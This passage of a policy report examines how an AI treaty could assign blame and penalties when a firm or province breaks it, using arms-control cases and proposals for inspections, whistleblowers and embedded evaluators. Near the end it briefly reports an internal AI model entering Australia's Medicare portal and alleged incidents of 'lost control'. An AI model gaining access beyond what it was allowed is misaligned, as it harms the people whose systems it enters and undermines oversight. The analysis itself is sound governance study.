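President Pervez Musharraf said that Khan had acted alone, without help from the army. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day (PBS). How much officials knew remains disputed. A British think-tank report called the sales to Libya "almost exclusively private business transactions, beyond state control", but its writer, Mark Fitzpatrick, said past governments' knowledge of Khan's wider dealings was "open to debate", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. A retired Pakistani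 general told Newsline (2004) that Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief at the time of the Iranian sales, must have approved them. Beg called the allegation a fabrication. Khan withdrew his confession in 2008, saying he had not made it freely.

The network collapsed in 2003. IAEA inspectors were tracing the origin of Iran's centrifuges, and in October Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya then gave up its weapons programme and disclosed its suppliers. Pakistani officials were still denying the sales in January 2004, when one minister called the Libyan reports "total madness" (Arms Control Association).

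The United States needed Musharraf's help against al-Qaeda and in Afghanistan. The White House blamed Khan and avoided criticising Musharraf or the pardon (Arms Control Association, *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*). Pakistan refused to let American officials question Khan directly (Congressional Research Service, 2005). In September 2004 it passed an export-control law with prison terms of up to 14 years, but its foreign minister indicated that the law would not apply to past sales (Nuclear Threat Initiative).

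### Help them or punish them

Political scientists and lawyers disagree about why states break treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they negotiated them to suit their interests and constantly reconsidering old promises takes a lot of work. They argued that when governments fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or skill to carry it out, or changes at home take longer than expected. Because sanctions are costly, slow and hard to organise, Chayes and Chayes preferred consultation, technical help and steady pressure on governments to explain themselves.

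In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that most states keep most treaties, but suspected that this was because most treaties require little. They called an agreement "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A deep agreement makes cheating more tempting, so it needs heavier penalties.

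The uranium experiments in South Korea fit the Chayes view best. A ministry that had supervised its laboratory badly got better rules and more training, and the IAEA found no sign that the undeclared experiments had continued. But the treaty text wasn't ambiguous, and the scientists confessed only because they expected inspectors to catch them.

Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues. It was deliberate, expensive and clearly illegal, so technical help would have been pointless. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors or penalties. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, likewise attribute the failure to weak verification and reliance on states' own reports. But nobody tried penalties, so the case can't show that they would have stopped the programme.

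During years of consultation over the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet government offered only its cover story. It backed down once the radar was blocking an arms treaty that Gorbachev wanted, which supports the enforcement theory. The planners had committed the breach to save money on a building site, a more ordinary reason than either theory would suggest.

The American government was lenient over Khan mainly because it needed President Pervez Musharraf's cooperation on more urgent matters, and Musharraf would have borne any penalty. Neither theory explains this response, since it had little to do with Pakistan's capacity or the depth of any agreement.

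A limit on AI training would be a deep agreement by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's definition, because it would require a large change from what would happen without it. Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training runs of a size that firms already carry out. Inside a divided party, violations can result both from a lack of capacity to comply and from the gains of cheating. A provincial regulator may lack trained inspectors while the developer it supervises makes a lot of money from an illegal run. Foreign governments could then train the regulator and penalise the developer.

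### What an excuse is worth

Suppose that breaching an AI treaty gains a state 10 units of advantage, that others detect a breach half the time, and that the penalty when they do is 30. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 30 = 15, so a state would lose 5 on average by cheating and has no reason to do it.

Now suppose the state blames a firm whenever other parties catch it cheating, and they accept the excuse 60 per cent of the time. The state then faces the penalty in only 40 per cent of detected cases, so the expected penalty falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 30 = 6, and cheating brings a net gain of 4.

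Other parties could reject every excuse, but they would then punish honest governments for their firms' misconduct. If a government's firms breach the treaty with probability 0.2 a year, others detect half of those breaches, and the government loses 30 for each one detected, its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3 a year. It would be better off leaving an agreement that was otherwise worth only 2 a year to it.

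| How often others accept the excuse | A cheating state's average result per breach | An honest government's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Loses 5 | 3 |
| One time in three | Breaks even | 2 |
| 60 per cent of the time | Gains 4 | 1.2 |
| Always | Gains 10 | 0 |

Changing the penalty doesn't solve the problem. If others accept the excuse 60 per cent of the time, a penalty of 50 is just enough to stop the cheating, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 = 10. The honest government then loses an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 a year, the same as in the table's break-even row. As long as other parties can't tell a true excuse from a false one, the expected penalty for a breach has to be 10, however they combine penalties and excuses, and the honest government always loses a fifth of that a year on average.

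Better evidence about who was responsible would change the result. If others accepted 80 per cent of true excuses and only 20 per cent of false ones, a cheating state would lose 2 on average, while the honest government's loss would fall to 0.6 a year. Even modest evidence of the kind described in the previous section could therefore keep an honest government in the agreement.

The example treats the breach rate of 0.2 as fixed, although a government can lower it by hiring inspectors. Halving the rate reduces the government's average yearly loss by 1.5 if other parties accept no excuses, but by only 0.6 if they accept 60 per cent of them. Strictness therefore gives a government more reason to police its firms, much as the legal duty to prevent private harm does, but only if it has the means to do so. Under a strict rule, a government with no power over its provinces bears the loss every year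 and cannot reduce it.

### A discount for confessing

One middle course is to reduce the penalty for a government that promptly reports and repairs a breach. Suppose the other parties accept no excuses, but lower the penalty from 30 to 6 in such cases. An honest government that discovers an illegal run then has good reason to report it, because the penalty for staying silent would average 15. If it finds every breach, its penalties average 1.2 a year.

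The repair has to take away most of what the breach gained. This may be hard in AI, because engineers will still remember how they trained a model after their government surrenders every copy. If that knowledge is worth 5 and the discounted penalty is 6, a state that cheats and then confesses gets 5 − 6 = −1, so the discount still doesn't make cheating worthwhile. A discounted penalty of 4 would, because the state would come out ahead by 1.

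The timing of a confession matters even more, because a state that confessed only when it expected to be caught would keep the full 10 half the time and lose 1 the other half, for an average gain of 4.5. The discount therefore has to end before the state knows that others suspect it, perhaps a few days after the run began or after its own officials discovered the run. South Korea's scientists confessed four years late, when the sampling was already on its way.

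The IAEA's record suggests that other parties treat a state more leniently if it cooperates, even when its leadership ordered the breach. Libya had run a secret nuclear weapons programme that nobody could blame on a few scientists. After it gave the programme up, the IAEA board found it in non-compliance in March 2004 but reported the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The next month the United States stopped applying a sanctions law to Libya. In November 2003, Iran also delayed a finding of non-compliance by promising to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. The board made that finding in September 2005, after Iran had resumed part of the suspended work. Goldschmidt reports that Iran later tried to exploit the board's inconsistency by comparing its own treatment with that of other countries.

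Goldschmidt proposes separating the finding of non-compliance from the penalty. Any special report on a state that the IAEA's director general sends to the board would count as a report of non-compliance unless the director general stated otherwise, and the board would still be free to respond mildly. An AI treaty could adopt this practice. Its council would always record a firm's illegal run as a breach by the party, and would consider the party's cooperation only when deciding on the penalty. Governments would then have less to gain from arguing about whether a breach had happened.

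### Penalties for the firm or agency

Other parties can also act directly against whoever carried out the breach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking licences to use chips, making chips shut themselves down once they exceed a limit, and restricting trade with those responsible. The United States has done something similar in other fields. In March 2003 it imposed sanctions on Khan's laboratory over missile dealings with North Korea, but not on Pakistan. In 2009, about five years after Khan's network was closed, it added sanctions on Khan himself and a dozen of his associates.

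Trade restrictions on only the firm that cheated don't require anyone to decide whether the country's leadership was involved. They also leave other firms in the country free to trade, which gives those firms a reason to stay within the rules. They work best against a company with a lot to lose abroad, such as a large AI developer that depends on imported chips and foreign customers.

A government that wants to cheat could set up a small firm with nothing to lose, lend it chips for one training run and close it when other parties complain. A penalty of 30 on that firm would not hurt the state, which would keep its gain of 10. Penalties should therefore follow the chips, the model and the people, because replacing 3,000 H100s is far more expensive than registering a new company.

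Foreign governments also need the home government to arrest a firm's managers or search its offices. As with the Linfen prosecutions, the home government's response is evidence about its role in the cheating. Pakistan pardoned Khan within a day and then refused to let anyone question him, which should have counted against the claim that he acted alone.

### Steps between a question and a penalty

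Baker and colleagues suggest a series of escalating responses to unclear findings, starting with a request for clarification. They cite earlier arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts to handle the early steps. The United States and the Soviet Union had such a commission for the ABM Treaty, but it did not settle the dispute over Krasnoyarsk. A commission works well when the facts are unclear, but both sides privately understood the facts about Krasnoyarsk.

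An investigation of one firm or site is a mild penalty, because it disrupts work and exposes secrets. Baker and colleagues note that this penalty gives the inspected party a reason to keep its records in order. An investigation also mainly affects the suspected part of the state, so other parties can begin one before they know whether the leadership was involved.

Temporarily switching off a cluster stops most of the harm while the investigation continues. At $2 per chip per hour, a week without a cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost about $3.4 million, a small price if the alternative is a dangerous model or a broken treaty. But a pause at a declared site gives no assurance about undeclared ones. Rivals could also make repeated false accusations to disrupt a successful competitor, so a treaty might require the accuser to pay for the lost time if investigators find nothing.

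The last step is a partial penalty, meant to stop a state from adding up many ambiguous breaches into a large one. In the invented example, if monitors are 40 per cent sure that the state ordered a breach and so impose 40 per cent of the full penalty, the penalty is 12. With a one-in-two chance of detection, the expected penalty is 6, so the state still gains 4 by cheating, the same as if others accepted its excuse 60 per cent of the time. A partial penalty deters cheating in this example only if it is above 20. It could start lower for a first incident and rise with each repetition.

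Most details of how other parties would respond have yet to be worked out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the design of an escalation ladder as an open research question and describes the US government as best placed to answer it. Wasil and colleagues leave responses to confirmed breaches for future work. The measures in Scher and colleagues' draft are the same whoever was behind a violation.

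Escalating penalties also require someone willing to impose them. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the IAEA can't punish anyone itself, and that Russia blocked stricter measures against Syria in the Security Council after Syria had broken the chemical weapons ban. In a treaty led by the United States and China, neither is likely to vote for a serious penalty against itself, so the strongest responses would probably be whatever the other country was prepared to do alone.

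### Whether punishment helps the people who want to comply

Penalties on a whole country affect the officials who opposed the breach as well as those who committed it. They can strengthen the officials who opposed it by giving them an argument for compliance, or weaken them by making them look allied with foreigners.

American pressure helped at Krasnoyarsk. When Shevardnadze announced that the radar would be dismantled, critics at home, apparently in the military, complained that he was forgetting Soviet interests. He could answer that the decision saved the ABM Treaty and opened the way to an agreement on strategic weapons. This was true because the United States had mostly applied pressure by withholding that agreement, which Gorbachev wanted, and had named the radar's removal as the one condition for it. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist, also helped by getting permission to take American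 congressmen to the site in 1987. They took over a thousand photographs, which made the cover story harder to sustain.

The people who favoured openness about germ weapons did worse. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry circulated a draft that would have told the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and offered to exchange some information. Yazov objected on 10 January, and a deputy foreign minister withdrew the wording the next day. The ministry could not cite a foreign demand, because the Americans and British did not protest for another four months. They then did so privately, and Shevardnadze joined the cover-up. The surviving papers don't show whether louder pressure would have helped the foreign ministry or helped Gorbachev's opponents to remove him.

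In Pakistan the threat of punishment discouraged the government from finding out the truth. Officials told Newsline that a major reason for not extending the investigation to the army was that the findings might harm the country, and Musharraf warned that proof of official complicity could bring UN sanctions. If the penalty depends on whether the leadership knew, an honest investigation can bring punishment on the whole country. This is another reason to record the breach in every case and reduce the penalty only for governments that investigate themselves.

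South Korea's experience was the most encouraging. The new inspection rules put pressure on the laboratory before it faced any prospect of a penalty, and its scientists had to tell their own ministry what they had done. Afterward, the ministry had more control over them.

The easiest penalty to impose on a whole country under an AI treaty would be a ban on chip exports to it. The ban would punish developers that had obeyed the limits along with the one that had not, and it would strengthen officials who want the country to be self-sufficient in chips. A ban that ended when the government closed one named site and handed over one named model would do less of this damage. Even then, those who opposed the limits may just wait for another chance to break them. Krepon offers as speculation that Russia's generals built the missiles that ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019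 because they had never accepted Gorbachev's concessions.

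## Proposals to let inspectors see inside governments and firms

Foreign governments could target their penalties better if they could see which part of a state had cheated. Several proposals keep the state as the only party to an AI agreement but let outsiders examine the agencies that compile its official statement and the firms that supply the facts for it.

### Chemical plants and national authorities

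The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a well-developed system of this kind. Each party must make the acts the convention bans crimes under its own law, for people and companies in its territory and for its citizens abroad. It must also have a national authority, which collects reports from chemical companies and passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors then visit private plants. They give at least 48 hours' notice before inspecting plants that handle the more dangerous industrial chemicals, and can stay for up to 96 hours.

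A visit lets inspectors compare what the plant did, what it told the national authority and what the authority declared. If the plant's report was accurate but the authority's declaration wasn't, the fault lies in a government office. If the plant's report was false, suspicion falls on the company. Inspectors under an AI agreement could make the same comparison with a data centre's logs, its operator's report and the national register.

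The Chemical Weapons Convention depends on each party passing laws to carry it out. By the early 2020s nearly every party had named a national authority, but only about three in five had reported laws covering all the main obligations. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and OPCW inspectors first visited American chemical companies in 2000. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Domestic courts also decide which acts count as crimes under these laws. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had been convicted under the American law for spreading toxic chemicals to hurt her husband's lover. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault.

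The OPCW's routine inspections work much better against a dishonest plant manager than against a dishonest government, because the government decides what to declare. Syria joined the organisation in 2013 and filed a declaration with large gaps, which the OPCW spent more than a decade asking about. After President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, the OPCW counted more than 100 suspected sites that Syria had not declared.

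The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with hidden sites through challenge inspections. Any party can demand one anywhere in another party's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No party has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states don't use this right when a great power backs the suspected violator. They suggest that anomalies in monitored computing should automatically trigger an AI inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation.

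Scher and colleagues modelled their draft's challenge inspections on the convention's but reversed the voting rule. An inspection needs the consensus of their Executive Council, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own sites. If the Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. A rule like the OPCW's would make challenge inspections far more useful against the two countries that matter most, but those countries might then refuse to sign.

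An AI inspectorate would also struggle to keep its staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and nuclear inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who hope to work for a firm they inspect also have a reason to be lenient with it.

### Inspectors and Party bodies in China

China has accepted IAEA inspections under an agreement in force since 1989. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring into force an additional protocol, which has wider reporting duties. The inspectors deal with the China Atomic Energy Authority, which belongs to the industry ministry's system, while a separate safety regulator is part of the environment ministry. Neither body is independent of the Communist Party, but the 2025 study of how an AI treaty might fail in China recommended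 this arrangement as a model.

The precedent is narrow. The IAEA chooses sites to inspect from a list of civil facilities that China offers, has inspected only a few of them, and doesn't try to establish whether China has undeclared weapons material. The United States has a similar arrangement. China also stopped filing voluntary annual reports on its civil plutonium after 2017, while it was building reactors that can produce more of it. Still, foreigners have been able to work with Chinese officials for decades at sites the leadership has agreed to open. An AI agreement on the same terms might get inspectors into commercial data centres in Guizhou but not into an army laboratory.

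The same study suggested that Party committees inside Chinese technology firms could help enforce a treaty. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Party organisations, and the Party's charter calls for one wherever at least three Party members work. A committee might notice that engineers were hiding a training run from the regulator, and its secretary could get a manager's attention faster than a foreign inspector could.

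However, a Party committee answers to the leadership that foreign governments want to check. It might expose a violation by a firm acting alone, but if the leadership had ordered the violation, the committee's job would be to keep it quiet. Committees may also fail to report unauthorised violations, because in private firms the secretary is often one of the managers, and committees usually report to the local Party organisation, which may be protecting the firm. Other parties could welcome the committees as part of China's own enforcement but give no weight to their assurances.

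### Certifying a country's regulation

An international body could also check how well a government regulates its developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". A few major states would found the body and agree on minimum standards, and it would judge whether each country's regulation met them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. A summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), adds that a country could lose out if its rules were too lax or it failed to enforce them. The plan leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

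Certification would show whether the regulator has inspectors, visits sites and punishes violators, which a declaration of chips and training runs does not. The hard case is a country with sound national rules but a province that ignores them.

Suppose a country has twenty large data centres, five of them in a province whose office never checks anything. The country passes if the certifying body reads only the national law, or if the government picks the four sites that the body visits. If the body picks four sites at random, it has a 72 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the neglected sites, and with eight the chance is 95 per cent. But a neglected site may look fine on the day, and if inspectors detect the problem on only half of their visits to such sites, four random visits have a 43 per cent chance of revealing it.

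The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and is one of the plan's models, has dealt with this problem by grading countries' laws and results separately. It reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had put its recommendations into their rules satisfactorily, but results lagged well behind. The United States in 2016 and China in 2019 both got its lowest grade for preventing criminals from misusing companies, but neither was put on its public "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring.

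Once the AI body had found the lax province, it would have to decide whether to refuse the certificate. Refusal would punish fifteen well-run sites for lapses at the other five, although the loss of trade might push the central government to act. A partial penalty seems better. When American aviation officials downgraded Mexico's safety oversight in 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. Similarly, the AI body could freeze new chip sales to the country until central inspectors had visited the province.

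Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, warn of two common failures: the certificate may not match what people do in practice, or the programme may not achieve its goal even when they comply. The body might also struggle to compare countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the rules of twenty jurisdictions cover similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea include a number in their definition of the models they regulate. Expelling the United States or China from the AI trade would hurt every other member, so those two would probably get the most lenient interpretation of the standard.

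### People who come forward

Staff know things that no register contains, such as who gave an order. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check developers, along with human auditors, software and hardware. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, workers and officials could report violations anonymously to the treaty body. Parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and mistreating a whistleblower would itself be a violation.

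If each person on a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it each year, the chance that someone will report it within a year is 87 per cent for a project with 200 people and 18 per cent for one with 20. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance for the 200-person project also falls to 18 per cent. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet about fifteen years passed before Pasechnik became its first senior defector to the West.

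In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed in a Moscow newspaper that Russia was still developing new nerve agents while it negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty had no procedure to protect him, and the authorities jailed him and charged him with disclosing state secrets. They dropped the case in 1994.

Current law gives AI staff some protection, mostly for reports to their own government.

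| Place | What protects AI staff | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | General whistleblower laws, for example on securities fraud | No statute written for AI staff; a dangerous practice may be legal |
| California | SB 53 protects staff who handle serious safety risks when they report to managers, the Attorney General or federal authorities | Its special protection doesn't cover most of a developer's other staff |
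| European Union | Since August 2026, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act | Leaves national-security secrets to national law |
| China | The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report a threat to network security and tells officials to keep the person's name confidential | Reports go to the state; passing secrets to a foreign body is a crime |

None of these laws was written for reports to an international inspectorate. An American engineer who described a model to foreign inspectors might break the law. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets covers confidential reports to American officials or a lawyer, and export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. A Chinese engineer would face much greater danger, because the penalty for passing state secrets abroad can be life imprisonment. If a treaty promised to protect people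 who report, each party would need to change such laws before anyone relied on that promise.

Staff may be afraid to speak to inspectors even where the law protects them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would reduce what staff tell inspectors.

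Whistleblowers can also be wrong or dishonest. An employee with a grudge could invent a violation, and a foreign intelligence service could plant one. Scher and colleagues considered letting states pay for good information but noted that governments may see this as paying their citizens to betray them.

### Interviews and signatures

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would also interview people who have worked on restricted research or now work close to it. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Thirteen interviewers could see all of them in a year if each saw two people a day for 200 days. If two engineers from the same project gave different accounts of a training run, inspectors would know where to look next.

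The draft also lets the researcher's home state oversee each interview "to ensure no misconduct". With an official in the room, a researcher is unlikely to say that the ministry ordered the run. UN inspectors in Iraq had the right to private interviews from November 2002, but many of the scientists they approached insisted on a witness or a tape recorder. Even a private interview doesn't protect a researcher if the government knows who attended and can punish them for whatever inspectors find later. Interviewing everyone on a list for the same length of time would at least hide who talked.

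Another option is to make named people accountable for each site. The person who runs a data centre would sign a statement of its chips and workloads, and an official of the national authority would sign to confirm that someone had checked it. The signatures would show inspectors whom to question and how far up the hierarchy a false statement had gone. Like people who sign company accounts, both signatories would have a reason to demand evidence from the people below them.

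British banking has a similar system, in which senior managers answer personally for their parts of a bank. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 after a computer migration locked customers out of their accounts. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready and had not checked them well enough. The official who signs for a data centre would depend on suppliers in much the same way.

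A government could defeat the arrangement by choosing as signatory a junior official who knows nothing and can take the blame. The treaty might therefore require signatories to have the power to stop work at the site. Inspectors could test that power by asking a signatory to switch off part of a cluster. In a Chinese firm, the Party secretary could sign too, so an unauthorised breach would go on the secretary's record.

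### Voters and campaigners as inspectors

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai explains in *Why Comply?* (2005) how a treaty with weak penalties can still change what a government does. In her model, a government wants to stay in office and faces one domestic group that gains from compliance and another that loses. Each group's influence depends on how many votes it can move and how well it can tell what the government has done. She applies the model to a 1985 European agreement to cut sulphur emissions, which had no serious means of enforcement.

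In a rough example with invented numbers, people who want an AI limit make up 30 per cent of voters but notice only one breach in ten, so on average 3 per cent of voters punish the government for allowing one. Voters who depend on AI firms make up 5 per cent and always notice when officials stop a training run. The government therefore loses more votes by enforcing the limit than by ignoring it. If an international body published its inspection results and the first group then noticed half of the breaches, the government would lose 15 per cent of voters by ignoring the limit and still only 5 per cent by enforcing it, without any foreign government having to impose a penalty.

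There is good reason to publish as much of an inspection as security allows, including which agency refused to cooperate. Naming the office at fault gives domestic critics something more specific to demand than a finding that "the United States has failed to comply." But this only works if voters care. Voters could smell sulphur pollution and see dead forests, whereas an AI limit may protect them from something that hasn't happened yet. AI firms can also pay to persuade the public that the limit is foolish.

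The argument works less well for China than for the United States, because China's national leaders face no competitive elections and its police supervise foreign campaign groups. A Chinese group that used a foreign inspector's report against its own government could be in serious trouble. Local officials are a more realistic target, since the central government sometimes tolerates complaints about them. Publicity may therefore help against a disobedient province but hardly at all against the national leadership.

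### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two American developers have begun, without any treaty, to let outsiders work inside their offices. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to employees' and could publish their findings. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Later that month six companies signed the White House Accord, which calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator but has no legal force.

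Evaluators wanted to see more of a model's history. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter saying that evaluators must control their own reports, must not be owned by developers, and must not be paid according to what they find.

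The companies were slower to give up control of the reports. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, partly because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

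On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest need its approval before they publish. Only METR was in the top tier. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. California had just sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

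The terms for three of the teams differ a good deal.

| Team | Size and duration | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools like those of Anthropic's own risk teams; staff may talk to it almost as they would to a colleague | Its findings, without prior approval; Anthropic can redact narrow categories agreed beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and claims; staff whom OpenAI selects | Its conclusions, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence |
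| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many past transcripts | Results on released models only; OpenAI can ask for redactions |

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report its requests and any that OpenAI refuses. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the full findings.

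The limit on internal models is serious because the model that entered Australia's Medicare portal was also internal. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, it could tell the committee but not the Australian government.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that, under its terms, it can't publish information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule protects readers from rumor. But it also treats OpenAI as a single actor for publication, because the report can't include an engineer's disagreement with management unless management confirms the account or Apollo finds other proof.

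Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI describes the arrangement as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators' findings may have little influence on what a company decides to build. Neither company's public terms let an evaluator stop a training run.

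Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work full time inside the largest banks. Those examiners have legal authority, but they can still become too close to the bank. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, who had been examining Goldman Sachs. She said she was dismissed for refusing to soften a finding, but the New York Fed denied that this was the reason. In her secret recordings, which journalists published in 2014, supervisors seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. An evaluator whom an AI developer invites is under even more pressure, because the developer can decline to invite them back.

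A treaty would need evaluators whom the other parties also trusted. China has little reason to accept the findings of an American non-profit that works at the developer's invitation, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese institute's report on a Chinese firm. Scher and colleagues' draft would use American and Chinese auditors instead. Rivals have stationed inspectors at each other's weapons plants before. For thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors watched every truck that left a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Those inspectors stayed at the gate, but auditors at an AI developer would work inside, reading its records and questioning its engineers.

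## Proposals to give internal groups a formal place

Some arrangements let part of a state or firm sign, vote, make a declaration or receive notice in its own name. Few of these were first developed for AI. They differ from inspections, where an inspector can question an engineer or a provincial official without giving either a say in the agreement.

| Arrangement | What the internal group does | Status |
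|---|---|---|
| Labour-style representation | Employers and workers vote separately from their government | Precedent from labour law |
| Declaration of competence | The EU and its members each answer for listed duties | Precedent from the law of the sea |
| Federal clause | States or provinces decide whether to adopt a rule | Older precedent, now also in the Council of Europe's AI convention |
| Company pledge | Firms sign in their own names | In use for AI since 2023 |
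| Named decision owner | One person inside a firm answers for each major decision | Proposed for AI in 2026 |
| Notice to legislators | A committee hears of each autonomous cyber deployment | Proposed for AI in 2026 |

### Four delegates from each country

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, writes treaties, called conventions, on working conditions. Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so an American union delegate can support a convention that the American employers' delegate opposes. A convention needs two thirds of the votes cast to be adopted.

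Suppose 100 states attend and all 400 delegates vote, so a convention needs 267 votes. Governments have 200 votes, and employers and workers have 100 each. Governments can't adopt a convention alone, but they can if every worker delegate votes with them, even if every employer delegate is opposed. If employers and workers agree on a text that most governments dislike, they still need votes from 67 government delegates.

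Governments keep control of ratification, and a convention binds only the states that ratify it. But a vote to adopt a convention obliges every member government, even one that voted against it, to put the convention before its legislature, or whichever body has the power to act on it, within 12 to 18 months. If that body declines, the state only has to report on its law and practice. The United States has ratified 14 of more than 190 conventions.

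In 1996 the conference adopted a convention on people who work from home by 246 votes to 14, with 152 abstentions because the employers' group withheld its support. Fewer than twenty countries have ratified it. The workers' win in the vote did little to persuade governments that had other reasons not to ratify.

Delegates can also file complaints against states that break conventions they have ratified. In 1996, a complaint by 25 worker delegates about forced labour in Myanmar led to a commission of inquiry.

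### Seats for developers and their staff

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives votes only to governments, so the AI version described here is hypothetical. Each country would send two delegates from its government, one from its AI developers and one from those developers' staff.

Under the ILO's constitution, a government must choose its non-government delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations, where these exist. Under a similar rule for AI agreements, the developers' delegate from the United States might be nominated by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. A firm outside the forum could reasonably object to having its rivals speak for it.

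The staff seat would be harder to fill, because few AI researchers belong to a union. A secret ballot of technical staff at every large developer would be fairer than letting managers choose. But many voters would own shares in their employer, so their delegate might vote much as the company would. Reserving the seat for safety staff would give managers an indirect say, since they decide who works on safety. Neither delegate would represent the people outside the industry whom a dangerous model might harm, whereas the workers who vote on a safety rule in the ILO are mostly the people it protects.

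In China, the only legal unions belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads. The federation already supplies China's worker delegate at the ILO and would presumably fill the staff seat too. The ILO has never solved the problem of delegates controlled by their governments. In the 1920s, worker delegates repeatedly challenged the delegate from Fascist Italy's official unions, and in the 1950s employers objected to sitting with Soviet factory managers. The conference seated both anyway. The United States left the ILO from 1977 to 1980, partly in protest at such delegates.

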